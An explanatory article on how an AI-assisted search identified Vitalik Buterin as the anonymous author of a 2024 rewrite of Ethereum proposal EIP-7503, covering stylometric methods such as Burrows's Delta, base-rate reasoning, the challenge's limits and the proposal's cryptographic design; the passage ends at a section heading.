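# How AI identified Vitalik Buterin's anonymous Ethereum proposal rewrite

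## How authorship is inferred from text, and how Ethereum proposals are written

On 22 June 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, asked the public to find a document he had once published under another name, to test whether AI text analysis ends anonymity on the internet. Two weeks later he confirmed that the entrepreneur Franklyn Wang had found it using AI. According to BTC-ECHO's *Vitalik Buterin fordert die KI heraus*, a German trade report from July 2026, the document is a rewrite of the Ethereum proposal EIP-7503, and Buterin wrote it in Chinese, had it translated into English and then edited the translation by hand.

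Ethereum is a shared ledger that many independent computers keep synchronized. It has its own currency, ether, and can run programs. Buterin described the idea in 2013 and has discussed its design in public ever since. Kikar HaShabbat's *המומחה העולמי באתגר יוצא דופן*, a Hebrew news report from the day after the challenge, puts his public output at millions of words across blog posts, technical papers and forum discussions.

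That output makes him easy to identify, because identifying a writer always involves comparing texts. A phrase may turn up three times in a few pages by chance, but a million words give a more reliable picture of a writer's habits. Much of a prolific author's work is also probably in language models' training data. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models single texts, without web access or a list of names, and asked who had written them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave the right name for 92% of short stories by authors it had rated as well known to it, and for under 2% of texts by authors it had rated as unknown. The study relied on the model's own ratings because outsiders cannot inspect the training data, so the link between exposure and accuracy is a plausible inference.

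### Ethereum Improvement Proposals

An Ethereum Improvement Proposal, or EIP, is a public document that proposes a change to Ethereum or to the way its community works. It contains a technical specification and the reasons for the design. EIP-1, the proposal that contains the rules for these documents, sets no qualifications for authors. An author first discusses an idea on a public forum, then submits a draft in a fixed format. An editor checks that the draft makes technical sense and is properly formatted, gives it a number and adds it to the collection. Editors do not judge whether Ethereum should adopt the idea. The author must persuade people to support it, including the teams who maintain Ethereum's software if it would change the core protocol. A draft that wins support goes through review and a last call, typically of 14 days, before it becomes final. A draft that is inactive for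 six months becomes "stagnant", but an author or editor can revive it later.

Proposals are text files in a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share and revise code, and the repository keeps every earlier version. Non-authors can submit changes to an existing proposal. At least one author must give a GitHub username so that GitHub can notify that author, who can then approve or reject the changes. Authors can also hand a proposal over to someone new, and the rules encourage the original authors to stay on as co-authors. Someone who merely disagrees with a proposal's direction should write a competing one. A newcomer can therefore replace large parts of an existing proposal if its authors accept the changes.

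EIP-1 lets authors who prefer anonymity sign with only a username, and Ethereum's official list of proposals has many such entries, including "pinkiebell" and "5660-eth". Buterin is named on more than 30 of the listed proposals, at least nine of them as sole author. *EIP-7503* (Kambakhsh, Bateni and colleagues, 2023) proposes letting people destroy ether in secret and recreate the same amount elsewhere, using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement is true without revealing anything else. Its author line lists three personal names, a company and one username without a name, but doesn't record who wrote which passage.

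An EIP's writer is hard to identify from the text because the template fixes the order of the sections and much of the vocabulary, several people may have worked on the same proposal, and editors correct grammar and spelling. The "Rationale" section leaves the most freedom, since the author has to explain the reasons for the design and which alternatives were rejected.

### Burrows's Delta

Stylometry measures writing habits to compare texts and infer who wrote them. Much of it relies on function words, such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions, which a text needs whatever its subject. In a tutorial for historians, Laramée (2018) explains that people use these words largely without thinking, so the pattern varies less across a writer's work than general vocabulary does, and a forger would struggle to copy it.

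The classic case is the *Federalist Papers*, 85 essays in defence of the proposed US Constitution that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published in 1787 and 1788 under a shared pseudonym. Hamilton and Madison both said they had written twelve of the essays. Their average sentence lengths, 34.59 and 34.55 words, were too similar to settle the dispute. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace compared how often each man used common words such as "may", "also" and "an", and concluded that Madison had written all twelve.

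The literary scholar John Burrows later devised a measure called Delta, which handles any number of candidates at once. It works as follows.

1. Collect writing by several known authors and list the most frequent words in the whole collection.
2. For each word, work out what share of each author's text it makes up. Then take the mean of these shares (μ) and their standard deviation (σ), a measure of how far authors usually lie from the mean.
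3. Turn each author's share f into a z-score, z = (f − μ) / σ. A z-score of +1 means that the author uses the word one standard deviation more than average.
4. Calculate z-scores for the disputed text in the same way, with the same μ and σ.
5. For each author, take the difference between the two z-scores for every word, ignore the minus signs, and average the differences. The result is Delta, and the author with the lowest Delta is the best match.

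In symbols, for n words, Delta = (1/n) × Σ |z(author) − z(text)|.

The table shows an example with three words and two candidates, using invented numbers. Each cell for a writer gives the word's share of the text, followed by the z-score.

| Word | Mean | Standard deviation | Writer A | Writer B | Disputed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 6.0% | 0.5 | 6.5%, z = +1.0 | 5.5%, z = −1.0 | 6.4%, z = +0.8 |
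| of | 3.0% | 0.4 | 2.8%, z = −0.5 | 3.4%, z = +1.0 | 2.6%, z = −1.0 |
| but | 0.50% | 0.10 | 0.60%, z = +1.0 | 0.45%, z = −0.5 | 0.67%, z = +1.7 |

The z-scores for Writer A and the disputed text differ by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, so Delta is 1.4 / 3, or about 0.47. For Writer B the differences are 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, so Delta is 2.0, and Writer A is the better match. The example also shows why Burrows used z-scores instead of comparing percentages directly, which would let three or four very common words determine the result in every case. Writer A and the disputed text are 0.1 points apart on "the" and only 0.07 points apart on "but", yet the gap on "but" is stronger evidence because authors in this invented collection all use that word at nearly the same rate.

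Real results are rarely so clear. Laramée applied Delta, with 30 words, to *Federalist* 64, which historians attribute to Jay because a draft was found among his papers. Jay had the lowest score, meaning the closest match, at 1.535. The twelve disputed essays, treated as one more candidate, scored 1.537, while Madison scored 1.61 and Hamilton 1.77. The method gave the right answer by only 0.002, with just four other essays by Jay for comparison. Laramée also warns that choosing how many words to count is "something of a dark art", and that a test provides no meaningful evidence if a small change in that number changes the winner. A Delta score is also not a probability, and one candidate always comes closest even when the real author is not on the list.

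### Choosing, comparing and searching

Delta is suited to choosing among listed authors, where an investigator has one disputed text and writing samples from each suspect. Deciding whether two texts share an author is a different task, called verification. Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grammar as a behavioral biometric* that any choice among authors can be split into a series of verifications, so an investigator with ten suspects would check separately whether each one wrote the text. Verification requires a threshold for how similar two texts must be to count as the same author's, whereas choosing from a list requires only finding the closest match.

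Authorship analysis usually compares the disputed text with other people's writing as well as the candidate's. Nini and colleagues build a statistical model of the candidate's grammar and other models from a reference population, then calculate how probable the disputed text is under each. They divide the probability under the candidate's model by the probability under the population's to get a likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the evidence is if the candidate wrote the text than if someone else did. A ratio of 1 means the evidence supports neither possibility over the other.

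When an authorship test uses other people's writing for comparison, that writing has to be of a suitable genre. Nini and colleagues cite earlier work by Halvani on another verification method, which was right in 92% of cases when it compared chat logs with other people's chat logs. Its accuracy fell to 74% when the other people's texts were blogs, and to 54%, barely better than chance, when they were business emails or academic articles. Comparing Buterin's informal blog posts with formal technical proposals risks the same problem, because differences between genres can outweigh differences between people.

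Buterin's challenge was to find one document by a known author in a large pool. Checking a thousand documents means making a thousand separate judgments about authorship, any of which could be wrong. Searchers therefore tend to work in two stages, using a quick method to discard most of the pool and a more careful one to examine the rest. Well before the current generation of language models, Arabnezhad (2020) used this approach to link aliases on dark-web forums, which people reach through anonymising software, to aliases on ordinary forums. There were too many possible pairs to examine closely, so the method first narrowed them to a small set of candidates and then chose among those. Between 87% and 94% of the links it proposed were correct.

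### Wording, habits of explanation and subject matter

Clues to who wrote a text can come from its wording, the way it explains things, or its subject. They differ in how easily a writer can hide them and in how strongly they point to a particular author.

Wording includes everything Delta counts, along with punctuation, spelling and favourite phrases. A writer can easily change it. For example, Chinese has no articles, so when someone writes in Chinese and uses software to translate the text into English, the software determines where "the" and "a" appear.

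Authors also have deeper habits of explanation, such as whether they open with an example or a definition, which objections they think are worth answering, and how they justify a formula. These habits can survive a change of language. In their work on detecting AI text, Desai and colleagues similarly distinguish a document's prose from its ideas, meaning what the author decided to say, including the claims and their organisation. According to BTC-ECHO, Buterin said that the AI had picked up on his intellectual habits and his way of explaining mathematics and algorithms. There is no standard way to count these habits, so claims about them are harder to check than a Delta score.

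Subject matter is a strong clue to authorship, but it can mislead. Nini and colleagues show how it can affect a measurement that looks purely stylistic. Many programs count short runs of characters, and the run "f th" occurs in "if the" and "of the", which reflect grammar, but also in "grief therapy". A program might match two texts only because both discuss grief therapy. One remedy, from the researcher Efstathios Stamatatos, is to replace all but the most frequent words with asterisks before measuring anything. This improved results on texts that differed in topic or genre.

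Topic is some evidence of who might have written a document, but many people are interested in Ethereum's privacy, and a match on topic alone would fit them all. Facts that an author discloses outside the text help in the same way, and Buterin's hints narrowed the search before anyone analyzed the writing style. According to Kikar HaShabbat, he hinted that the document dated from between 2020 and 2026, was of medium importance, and was one of hundreds to thousands of publications connected with Ethereum.

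### Scoring a guess

Measuring how well a method works requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of the right answer. Jay's draft supplies it for *Federalist* 64. For the twelve disputed essays, there is only conflicting testimony from two interested parties. Desai and colleagues had an unusually clean source in 15,136 reviews written for a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviewers' names had never been public, but one of the researchers had co-chaired the conference's programme and could check the answers. In Buterin's challenge, Buterin himself knew the right answer.

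Suppose a pool holds 1,000 unsigned documents, and one writer wrote 10 of them. A program flags 20 documents as hers, and 8 of them are. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that are hers, is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Its recall, the share of her documents that it flagged, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. A more cautious program would flag fewer documents, and would probably have higher precision but lower recall.

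The prior is the probability of an answer before anyone considers the text. For a document picked at random, it is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The program flags 80% of the writer's own documents and about 1.2% of other people's (12 of 990), so a flag is 66 times as probable if she is the author, and this figure is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds of 10 to 990 by 66 gives odds of 2 to 3, which is the 40% already found by counting.

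If the pool contains just one document of hers, as in a search like Buterin's, the prior odds for the same program fall to 1 to 999. Multiplying them by 66 gives about 1 to 15, so a flagged document has only a 6% chance of being hers, because there are about twelve false alarms and only one true match. A searcher can improve these odds by finding stronger clues or by shrinking the pool before comparing documents.

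## The challenge and its result, June to July 2026

### The post of 22 June

Buterin posted the challenge on X, writing that he wanted to test recent claims that AI text analysis "will make online anonymity untenable". He didn't name anyone who had made them, but the journalist Kelsey Piper had published one such claim that spring. According to Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI*, she had tried AI models on her own writing, and both Claude and ChatGPT named her as the author of a college application essay from 15 years earlier. Piper concluded that current tools could probably identify the anonymous writing of anyone who has published a lot under their real name, unless they had taken extreme care for years to keep the two styles apart. Crypto.news called Buterin a strong test case because he has published far more than most people.

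In a challenge of only a few lines, Buterin wrote that at some point "this decade" he had written a published document of medium importance to Ethereum, "not under my name". He estimated that between 200 and 2,000 Ethereum documents were at least as important. He told readers to find it and said he had no idea how hard that would be. He set no deadline, offered no prize and did not limit the number of guesses.

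Buterin's estimate of between about 200th and 2,000th is the document's rank, not the size of the pool. Nobody keeps a list of Ethereum documents in order of importance, so a searcher who wanted to be sure of including the right one had to collect many less important documents too. Pool size makes a large difference even within Buterin's range. The imaginary program from the end of the previous section flags 80% of a writer's own documents and about 1.2% of other people's. Among 200 documents by other people, it would raise two or three false alarms, and a flagged document would have about a 25% chance of being the right one. Among 2,000, it would raise about 24 false alarms, and the chance would fall to 3%.

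Several news outlets changed the terms of the search when they paraphrased Buterin's post. He wrote "this decade", but Cointelegraph wrote "past decade", as did Kim, in *Vitalik Buterin Says He Published Ethereum Documents Anonymously*. A Turkish news report from July, *Vitalik Buterin'in meydan okumasını yapay zeka kazandı*, makes the same mistake. In June 2026, "this decade" meant the period since January 2020, while "the past decade" went back to mid-2016. Anyone who relied on the paraphrase would have searched an extra three and a half years unnecessarily. Kim also described fairly important "documents", in the plural, though Buterin had offered only one. A searcher who expects several targets will be too confident in each match. The errors did not affect the outcome, because the document dates from December 2024 and fits either period.

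Buterin's phrase "not under my name" could describe a text signed with a pseudonym, an unsigned text, or a text inside a document that credits other people. BTC-ECHO paraphrased it as publishing under another name, which suggests the first. The answer turned out to be EIP-7503, which already had three personal names on its author line. A searcher who discarded every document with named authors before comparing any writing would have missed it.

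### Thirteen days without an answer

crypto.news, reporting before anyone had found the document, expected one of two results. Either AI would trace the author through writing patterns, or anonymity would turn out to hold when the search area is large. But a search can also fail because nobody looked in the right place, and then the failure reveals very little about whether AI can recognise a writer.

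After 13 days without a correct answer, Buterin hinted that searchers were leaving out whole categories of documents. The hint concerned coverage, meaning whether the right document was in the pool being searched. Success also depends on recognition, meaning whether a method picks out the right document once it is in the pool. A search's chance of success is the chance of coverage multiplied by the chance of recognition.

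A failed search can make an AI seem worse at recognising authors than it is, because the document may be missing from the searcher's collection. Suppose, for illustration, that the collection has a 30% chance of including the document, and that the AI recognises it 80% of the time when it is included. The search would then fail in 76 of every 100 attempts, 70 times because the document was missing and six times because the AI overlooked it.

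Adding searchers helps less if they all look in the same places. With the same numbers, ten searchers who each built a collection independently would all fail only about 6% of the time. If all ten used one shared collection, they would all fail at least 70% of the time, because a document missing for one would be missing for everybody. Ethereum's writing is scattered across research forums, blogs, academic papers, specifications and the proposals repository, and the obvious starting points are the same for everyone. The same gap in everyone's collections could therefore explain the crowd's thirteen days of silence. Revisions are a plausible example, because someone who collects finished documents and their listed authors will easily miss a person who rewrote one later.

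Francesco Andreoli made one of the unsuccessful attempts, using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. His best candidate scored 18 out of 100, and he compared it with the writing of ten background authors. This comparison guards against the common error of choosing a document that resembles Buterin's work only because it resembles Ethereum writing in general, but ten people are a small sample of that writing. If an outsider's document were no more similar to Buterin's writing than to that of each of the ten, it would still rank closest to Buterin's by chance one time in eleven. A pool of 1,000 such documents would produce about 90 accidental matches, and the best of them might look convincing.

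A score of 18 out of 100 is also hard to interpret. It would mean an 18% probability only if, over many trials, 18% of documents with that score turned out to be Buterin's, and a single search cannot establish that. The low score was at least sensible, since some document always comes closest, and a method that always gave its top candidate a high score would be useless. Andreoli's attempt ended without an identification, and it can't show whether the model failed to recognise Buterin's writing or never examined the right text.

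### Wang's answer and Buterin's confirmation

According to *Vitalik Buterin'in meydan okumasını yapay zeka kazandı*, the entry from Franklyn Wang, who runs the company Co-Invest, named Buterin as the most likely author of an anonymous rewrite of EIP-7503 from December 2024, with a confidence of about 20%. That is close to Andreoli's 18 out of 100, although the two scales may have little in common. Even at about 20% confidence, the answer was well worth submitting because the challenge had no limit on guesses and no penalty for mistakes.

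Buterin's reply began "And ... we have a winner!" News outlets had reported the result by 7 July, so the confirmation came within about two days of the hint. The timing doesn't show how much the hint contributed. It may have led Wang to a kind of document he would otherwise have skipped, or he may already have been searching such documents.

In the same post, Buterin wrote that Wang's AI had picked up on "intellectual habits and style of math and algorithm explanation". These had bypassed his precautions "completely" because he had disguised only his prose. After the confirmation, Wang also wrote that the real clue had been the reasoning, not the words.

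Both men are well placed to comment, but their comments are interpretations. Buterin wrote the text and can judge whether the habits the AI described are really his, but he can't tell from this why the AI ranked him first. A language model can give plausible reasons for an answer it reached in some other way. Here it could have relied on the subject, since Buterin often writes about the privacy of Ethereum's users. One way to check would be to rewrite the mathematical explanations in another person's style, keeping the subject the same, and see whether Buterin dropped in the ranking.

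"Completely" may also be too strong. The disguise failed to prevent the identification, but it could have made Wang's system less confident. The system might have given Buterin a confidence well above 20% if he had written the same text directly in English. Testing this would require an undisguised version, which Buterin may never have written because he composed the original in Chinese.

### The challenge as an experiment

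The challenge had a great advantage over most attempts to unmask a writer because Buterin could confirm the correct answer. Crypto.news pointed out during the search that any result would be hard to judge without that confirmation. Buterin also announced the test before he knew how it would end, so a failure would have been as public as a success.

The document was also realistic. Buterin had published it about 18 months before the challenge, for unrelated reasons, and had already tried to hide his authorship. Volunteers in laboratory tests have less reason to disguise their writing carefully, and the testers usually give the software the right text. In this challenge, the searchers had to decide where to look, as a real investigator would.

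Outsiders have to take Buterin's word for the result, because his 22 June post did not include a cryptographic commitment that would have let them check it. To make one, he would have added a long string of random characters to the document's name, run both through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse, and published the code. Without the random characters, a searcher could have computed the code for every Ethereum document and looked for the match. After the challenge, Buterin would have revealed the name and the random characters, and anyone could have recomputed the code to confirm that he had not changed his answer. The omission matters little, since he had no obvious reason to accept a wrong answer, least of all one showing that his own precautions had failed.

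A more serious limitation is that the challenge involved a single text. One success in one trial is compatible with almost any success rate, with a standard 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100%. Piper's claim was about any writer with a large public record, and a single example cannot show how often it holds.

Buterin was also an unusual subject, both because he had a large public record and because he picked the document himself. He described the experiment as giving up "a piece of my own anonymity". People do not normally volunteer the texts they most need to keep secret, and they may well disguise those more carefully. But Buterin had taken more trouble over this one than many anonymous writers would, so the choice of text did not only favour the searchers.

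The number of searchers matters because only one of them has to succeed. If 100 people search independently and each has a 1% chance of finding the document, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. With 500 people, the chance is over 99%. The challenge therefore showed that somebody in a motivated crowd could find the text, which is a much weaker result than showing that a given person with an AI model could. A crowd may be the main threat to a famous writer, because many people are curious enough to try. The result is less informative for someone worried only about a suspicious employer, who is a single searcher.

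Nobody counted the wrong answers, so the searchers' overall precision is unknown. One correct answer would be 5% of the total if they proposed 20 documents, but only 0.5% if they proposed 200. People who found nothing also had less reason to publish their work than Wang did, and Andreoli's account is valuable partly because most failures go unreported. In an ordinary attempt to expose a pseudonymous author, no organiser picks out the right guess. The public would see Wang's answer among all the others, each with its own argument and perhaps its own score, and the wrong ones would attribute other people's work to the target.

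Buterin's participation also gave the searchers facts that a real investigator would often lack. They knew that the hidden document existed, who had written it, which field it belonged to and roughly when it had appeared. Wang could therefore check each document for one person's habits. An investigator usually has an anonymous text and wants to find its author. Someone with only the text of the EIP-7503 rewrite would have had to consider everyone capable of writing it, although that group may be fairly small among Ethereum's specialists in cryptography.

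The challenge had no comparison group, so it cannot measure how much the AI added. An experienced Ethereum researcher, shown the right document, might have recognised Buterin's way of explaining an algorithm without any software. Much of the success that headlines credited to the AI may also have come from a person's decision about which documents to examine. A fuller experiment would give the same documents to people with and without AI, use several volunteers, and record every guess. It would also include some volunteers who had no hidden document, to measure how often searchers confidently attributed one to them anyway.

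## The document: an anonymous rewrite of EIP-7503

EIP-7503, titled *Zero-Knowledge Wormholes*, is a plan for moving ether without leaving a public link between sender and recipient. Anyone can look up an ordinary Ethereum payment and see both addresses and the amount. Tornado Cash, an older privacy tool, breaks the link by pooling many people's deposits, but anyone can see who paid in, so depositors are easy to blacklist. Kambakhsh and colleagues wanted the deposit itself to look like an ordinary payment.

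### From deposit to withdrawal

An ordinary Ethereum address is a shortened hash of a public key, and whoever holds the matching private key can spend the ether there. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on Ethereum, also have addresses derived from hashes. Under EIP-7503, a user picks a secret random number, adds a fixed prefix, runs the result through the hash function SHA-256 and uses the last 160 bits as an address. No known private key or contract matches that address, so ether sent there is effectively destroyed, or "burned". To an observer, the transfer looks like a payment to a new account.

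The user later recovers the value with a new type of transaction that contains a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the user knows a secret and that the address derived from it received enough ether to cover the withdrawal. It doesn't reveal the secret or the address. The network then creates new ether and sends it to an address the user chooses. This doesn't inflate the currency, because the burned ether can never move again.

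The proof uses a Merkle tree to show that the deposit happened. The tree condenses all of a block's records into one short code, called the root. A short series of hashes, called a branch, is enough to check that a record belongs to the tree. The user runs this check inside the proof, so outsiders learn that the record exists but not which one it is.

Burned ether stays where it is, so the network needs a way to stop a user from claiming it twice. Each withdrawal includes a nullifier, which is a hash of the same secret with a different prefix. The network stores the nullifier and rejects any later withdrawal that reuses it. An observer can't trace the nullifier to the deposit address without reversing the hash. The proof also covers the rest of the transaction, so it becomes invalid if a thief copies it from a pending withdrawal and changes the recipient.

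Observers could still link a user's deposit and withdrawal by matching the amounts. If someone burns 20 ether and a new account later receives exactly 20, the two payments are probably connected. The proposal therefore allows partial withdrawals. A user who deposited 20 ether can withdraw 12, and the system records the remaining 8 as a "change deposit" for later use. It publishes only a hash of the remaining amount combined with a random number, so observers can't add 12 and 8 to find the original 20.

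The draft's formula for change deposits has a flaw that would let a user claim the same 8 ether repeatedly. For an ordinary deposit, the secret determines the address, so each deposit has one nullifier. The formula for a change deposit uses only the amount and the random number, so a user could choose a new secret for each claim and get a new nullifier each time. To prevent this, the published hash would also have to cover a secret.

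Finally, the user must supply the root of a list of deposits and prove that their deposit is on it. This idea comes from a 2023 paper on "privacy pools", which would let honest users show that their deposit belongs to a set with no known stolen funds, without revealing which deposit is theirs. EIP-7503 doesn't specify who compiles the lists and would accept any list, so the check is useful only to people who look at which list a user chose.

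### The cost of a collision

The scheme is safe only if nobody can spend ether from a burn address in the ordinary way. Finding a key or contract that fits one given address would take about 2^160 attempts, which is infeasible. Finding a match between any of many contracts and any of many burn addresses is much easier. Ethereum's CREATE2 instruction places a contract at an address computed from inputs that its creator chooses, so an attacker can calculate the addresses of huge numbers of possible contracts and compare them with burn addresses made from huge numbers of secrets. After finding a match, the attacker deposits ether at the shared address, withdraws the same amount with a proof, then creates the contract and takes the original ether too.

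An attacker who generates *a* contract addresses and *b* burn addresses has *a* × *b* pairs, each with a 1 in 2^160 chance of matching, and can expect one match when *a* × *b* = 2^160. If each address takes one hash, the attacker needs the fewest hashes by generating 2^80 of each. For comparison, the proposal notes that mining one Bitcoin block takes around 2^79 hashes, and Bitcoin's miners produce a block about every ten minutes.

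EIP-7503 therefore makes burn addresses harder to generate by requiring a proof of work. A secret is valid only if another hash of it ends in 24 zero bits, which happens about once in 2^24 (17 million) attempts. An ordinary computer takes a few seconds to find the one valid secret an honest user needs per deposit, but an attacker needs an enormous number of them.

It might seem that the attack now costs 2^80 × 2^24 = 2^104 hashes. But the attacker can respond by making fewer secrets and more contracts. The cost in hashes is

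cost = *a* + 2^24 × *b*, where *a* × *b* = 2^160.

The total work is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives *a* = 2^92 contract addresses and *b* = 2^68 valid secrets. Finding the secrets also takes 2^24 × 2^68 = 2^92 hashes, so the total is 2^93, though the proposal gives it as 2^92. The proof of work multiplies the work for each secret by 17 million but the work for the whole attack by only 4,096, because the attacker can compute more contract addresses and fewer secrets.

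A different attack uses two secrets that lead to the same burn address. The secrets have different nullifiers, so the attacker can withdraw a single deposit twice. Both secrets must pass the proof of work, so the attack takes about 2^104 operations. *Dual-Mode Remint*, a design note for a related token system, describes the proof of work as multiplying the attacker's computation by its full amount, which is correct for this attack but not for one that uses a secret and a contract.

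The proposal accepts that 2^92 hashes are possible but argues that the attack wouldn't pay, because anyone with that much computing power would have "a much more lucrative opportunity in Bitcoin mining". It caps each deposit at 32 ether, so one match yields at most 32 extra ether. The same number of hashes would indeed earn far more in Bitcoin mining. At 2^79 hashes per block, 2^92 hashes correspond to 8,192 Bitcoin blocks, or about eight weeks of work by the entire network. At 3.125 new bitcoin per block, the rate since April 2024, miners would earn 25,600 bitcoin.

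The economic argument has weak points, though. Ten times as much work on both sides produces about 100 times as many matches, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the work, so a larger attack costs less per match. An attacker might also profit in other ways, such as demonstrating the attack and betting on a fall in ether's price, a possibility raised in the discussion of *Wormholes and the cost of plausible deniability*, a later critique by mmjahanara and pierre. The critique concludes that burn addresses can't be both secret and securely unspendable while Ethereum's addresses have only 160 bits. It treats 2^80 work as too little for security and doesn't discuss the proof of work.

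### What the rewrite changed

A comparison with the text that Kambakhsh and colleagues posted on an Ethereum forum in 2023 separates most of the old writing from the new. The abstract, the first half of the rationale and the short sections on scalability, compatibility and security are almost unchanged. The detailed specification, the second half of the rationale and the conditions for implementing the proofs don't appear in the 2023 post. Other people may have made smaller edits in between, so some of the new sentences may predate December 2024.

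| Part of the design | 2023 forum text | Present text |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a deposit | Account balance, or a new tree of all transfers | Record of a transfer in one block |
| Partial withdrawal | No mechanism | Change deposits with hidden amounts |
| Nullifier | Hash of the secret and "123", as an example | Hash of a fixed prefix and the secret |
| Match between a burn address and a spendable one | Impossible by assumption | Cost of about 2^92 hashes |
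| Maximum deposit | None | 32 ether |
| Privacy-pool list | None | Compulsory |

Some of the additions address points raised in the forum. One participant wrote in 2023 that the design needed at least one of three things: partial withdrawals, fixed deposit sizes or a way to combine deposits. Change deposits allow partial withdrawals. Another reader of the thread that Kambakhsh and colleagues opened disputed the assumption that nobody could find matching outputs from two different hash functions. The reader argued that a search for matches depends only on the outputs being evenly spread, not on how the functions work internally. The collision calculation in the present text follows the same logic.

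The old assumption is still on the page, a few paragraphs above the calculation that contradicts it. The scalability section also doesn't match the new specification. It describes a benefit if one proof can cover many deposits, but the specification's proof covers only one. The page seems oddly inconsistent if you read it as a single author's argument.

The last name on the author line is 0xwormhole, a GitHub username. The account's user requested feedback on their additions to EIP-7503 at a meeting of Ethereum's core developers on 19 December 2024, according to Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #202 Writeup*. The chair asked the other developers to take a look. In a message, the user said they had extended the technical specification, were not an expert in cryptography and couldn't supply a complete implementation. The date and subject fit the rewrite Buterin has acknowledged,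 but he didn't mention the account in his post confirming Wang's answer, so its link to him remains an inference.

Ethereum's official site now marks EIP-7503 as stagnant. The reference implementation and several values in the specification are still listed as "to be determined". However, *ERC-8065* (Cui and 0xZPL, 2025) proposes a standard that applies the same method of burning and recreating to other tokens.

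The most serious later criticism of its privacy concerns the anonymity set, the deposits that a withdrawal could have come from. According to the 2023 abstract, this set includes every Ethereum account with no outgoing transactions. mmjahanara and pierre point out that the new specification makes it much smaller. Each withdrawal publishes the root of the block that contains the deposit, so an observer need only consider payments in that block, and Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds. Deposits outside the chosen privacy-pool list are also excluded.

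This weakness seems to result from using a simpler proof. The writer Emmanuel Awosika's explainer describes a version by Kambakhsh and colleagues in which a user proved that the burn address had a balance in Ethereum's overall state. That made the set much larger but required a more complicated proof. The rewrite's rationale lists avoiding such complications as an advantage. One reply to mmjahanara and pierre suggests proving a balance at some later block, which would largely restore the older method. Even then, the set would shrink over time, as a forum participant had warned in 2023, because people eventually spend from ordinary accounts, which rules those accounts out.

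### Habits of explanation

Buterin believed that his way of explaining mathematics and algorithms had revealed him as the author, and the passages that are not in the 2023 text do explain these subjects differently from the older ones. The reading below was made knowing that he was the author, and Wang's AI may have used other features.

The two documents differ most clearly in their passages on collisions. The 2023 EIP-7503 relies on the abstract properties of hash functions, defining the spendable and unspendable addresses as two sets and assuming that they don't overlap. The rewrite estimates how much work an overlap would take, limits what an attacker could gain, and compares the attack with a more profitable use of the same machines.

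The privacy-pool passage also relies on incentives. The author builds the check into a proof that users need anyway, so it adds no burden and the author expects nearly everyone to take part. Elsewhere, the author explains leftover change with three small numbers and compares a deposit to sending money to a friend. In the implementation notes, the author advises developers not to trust specialised compilers blindly and to put a circuit that people can check directly ahead of speed.

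Some of these habits are weak evidence. Core proposals often contain code-like formulas and constants in capital letters, so these are mainly features of the genre. The rewrite and Buterin's challenge post both use rough estimates ("approximately 2\*\*80" and "around 2\*\*79" in the rewrite, "~200 to 2000" in the post), but these are common among engineers, including many other Ethereum researchers. The comparison with Bitcoin mining is probably more distinctive, because an author could have just stated the number of hashes. Checking how often other Ethereum authors make this comparison would show how distinctive it is.

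The phrase "transparent setup" in the implementation notes may be a trace of the translation. In cryptography, a transparent setup needs no secret starting values, but the notes recommend reusing the setup from EIP-4844, which depends on secret values that its participants had to destroy. The text later rejects setups made for a single application, so the intended word was probably "universal". A native English speaker who knew the field could make the same slip, so it suggests little about the author.

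The mixture of authors also makes style harder to measure. The new explanatory prose is roughly 550 words, somewhat less than the surviving prose from 2023. A program that calculated Burrows's Delta for the whole page would mostly measure other people's writing, and one that used only the new passages would have very little text, all of it translated. Separating the new passages from the old is therefore essential for a method that counts words, but less important for a reader, human or machine, who can notice a single unusual argument.

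### Clues in the subject matter

The page also has clues unrelated to style. Its only formal reference is to the privacy-pools paper, *Blockchain Privacy and Regulatory Compliance*, which Buterin wrote with four others. The design depends on EIP-7708, which would make ether transfers leave a log entry that a proof can refer to, and the implementation notes recommend the setup from EIP-4844, a proposal for cheaper temporary data storage. Buterin is a listed author of both EIPs. In mid-2026 he was also promoting a plan to hide the connection between validators' deposits and withdrawals.

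Buterin has worked on so much of Ethereum, though, that almost anyone who extends it will build on his proposals. Awosika's explainer of the earlier design quotes one Buterin essay on privacy and recommends another on zero-knowledge proofs, but those citations don't suggest that Buterin wrote it. The reference to the privacy-pools paper could just as easily have come from one of Buterin's four co-authors, or from anyone who had read the paper and wanted to answer regulators' objections.

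Such a clue can be modest evidence. Suppose Buterin would certainly cite the paper in a proposal like this, and one in three other specialists would too. The likelihood ratio is then 3, so the citation triples the odds that he wrote the proposal. If the odds were 1 to 999 beforehand, they would rise only to 1 to 333.

A searcher also can't simply multiply the ratios for all these clues, because the clues tend to occur together whoever the author is. An author who works on Ethereum privacy is more likely to cite the paper, to need records of transfers and to know about the setup from EIP-4844. Multiplying the ratios would count much of the same evidence several times.

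## How the author was identified, and what 20% confidence means

According to *Vitalik Buterin'in meydan okumasını yapay zeka kazandı*, Wang's company analysed 27 documents, and its system assigned Buterin 20% confidence, roughly ten times the figure for the next candidate. Wang had used GPT-4 in a similar attempt to identify Bitcoin's creator in 2023, but did not get a confident result.

Nobody could repeat the search from this description. Buterin's confirmation, which links to what is apparently Wang's entry, doesn't specify the language model, the instructions Wang gave it, or how he chose the 27 documents. Neither do the reports in BTC-ECHO and the Turkish press. The system may have seen only the text of each document, or also the revision history, which would have revealed dates and usernames.

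It is also unclear how much Wang steered the work. He may have given an AI agent a broad task and let it collect and rank documents. Or he may have picked out promising privacy proposals and asked a model about each, perhaps several times with different instructions, before submitting the most convincing answer. The published figures are consistent with both accounts, but the AI would deserve far more credit in the first.

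### Documents or authors

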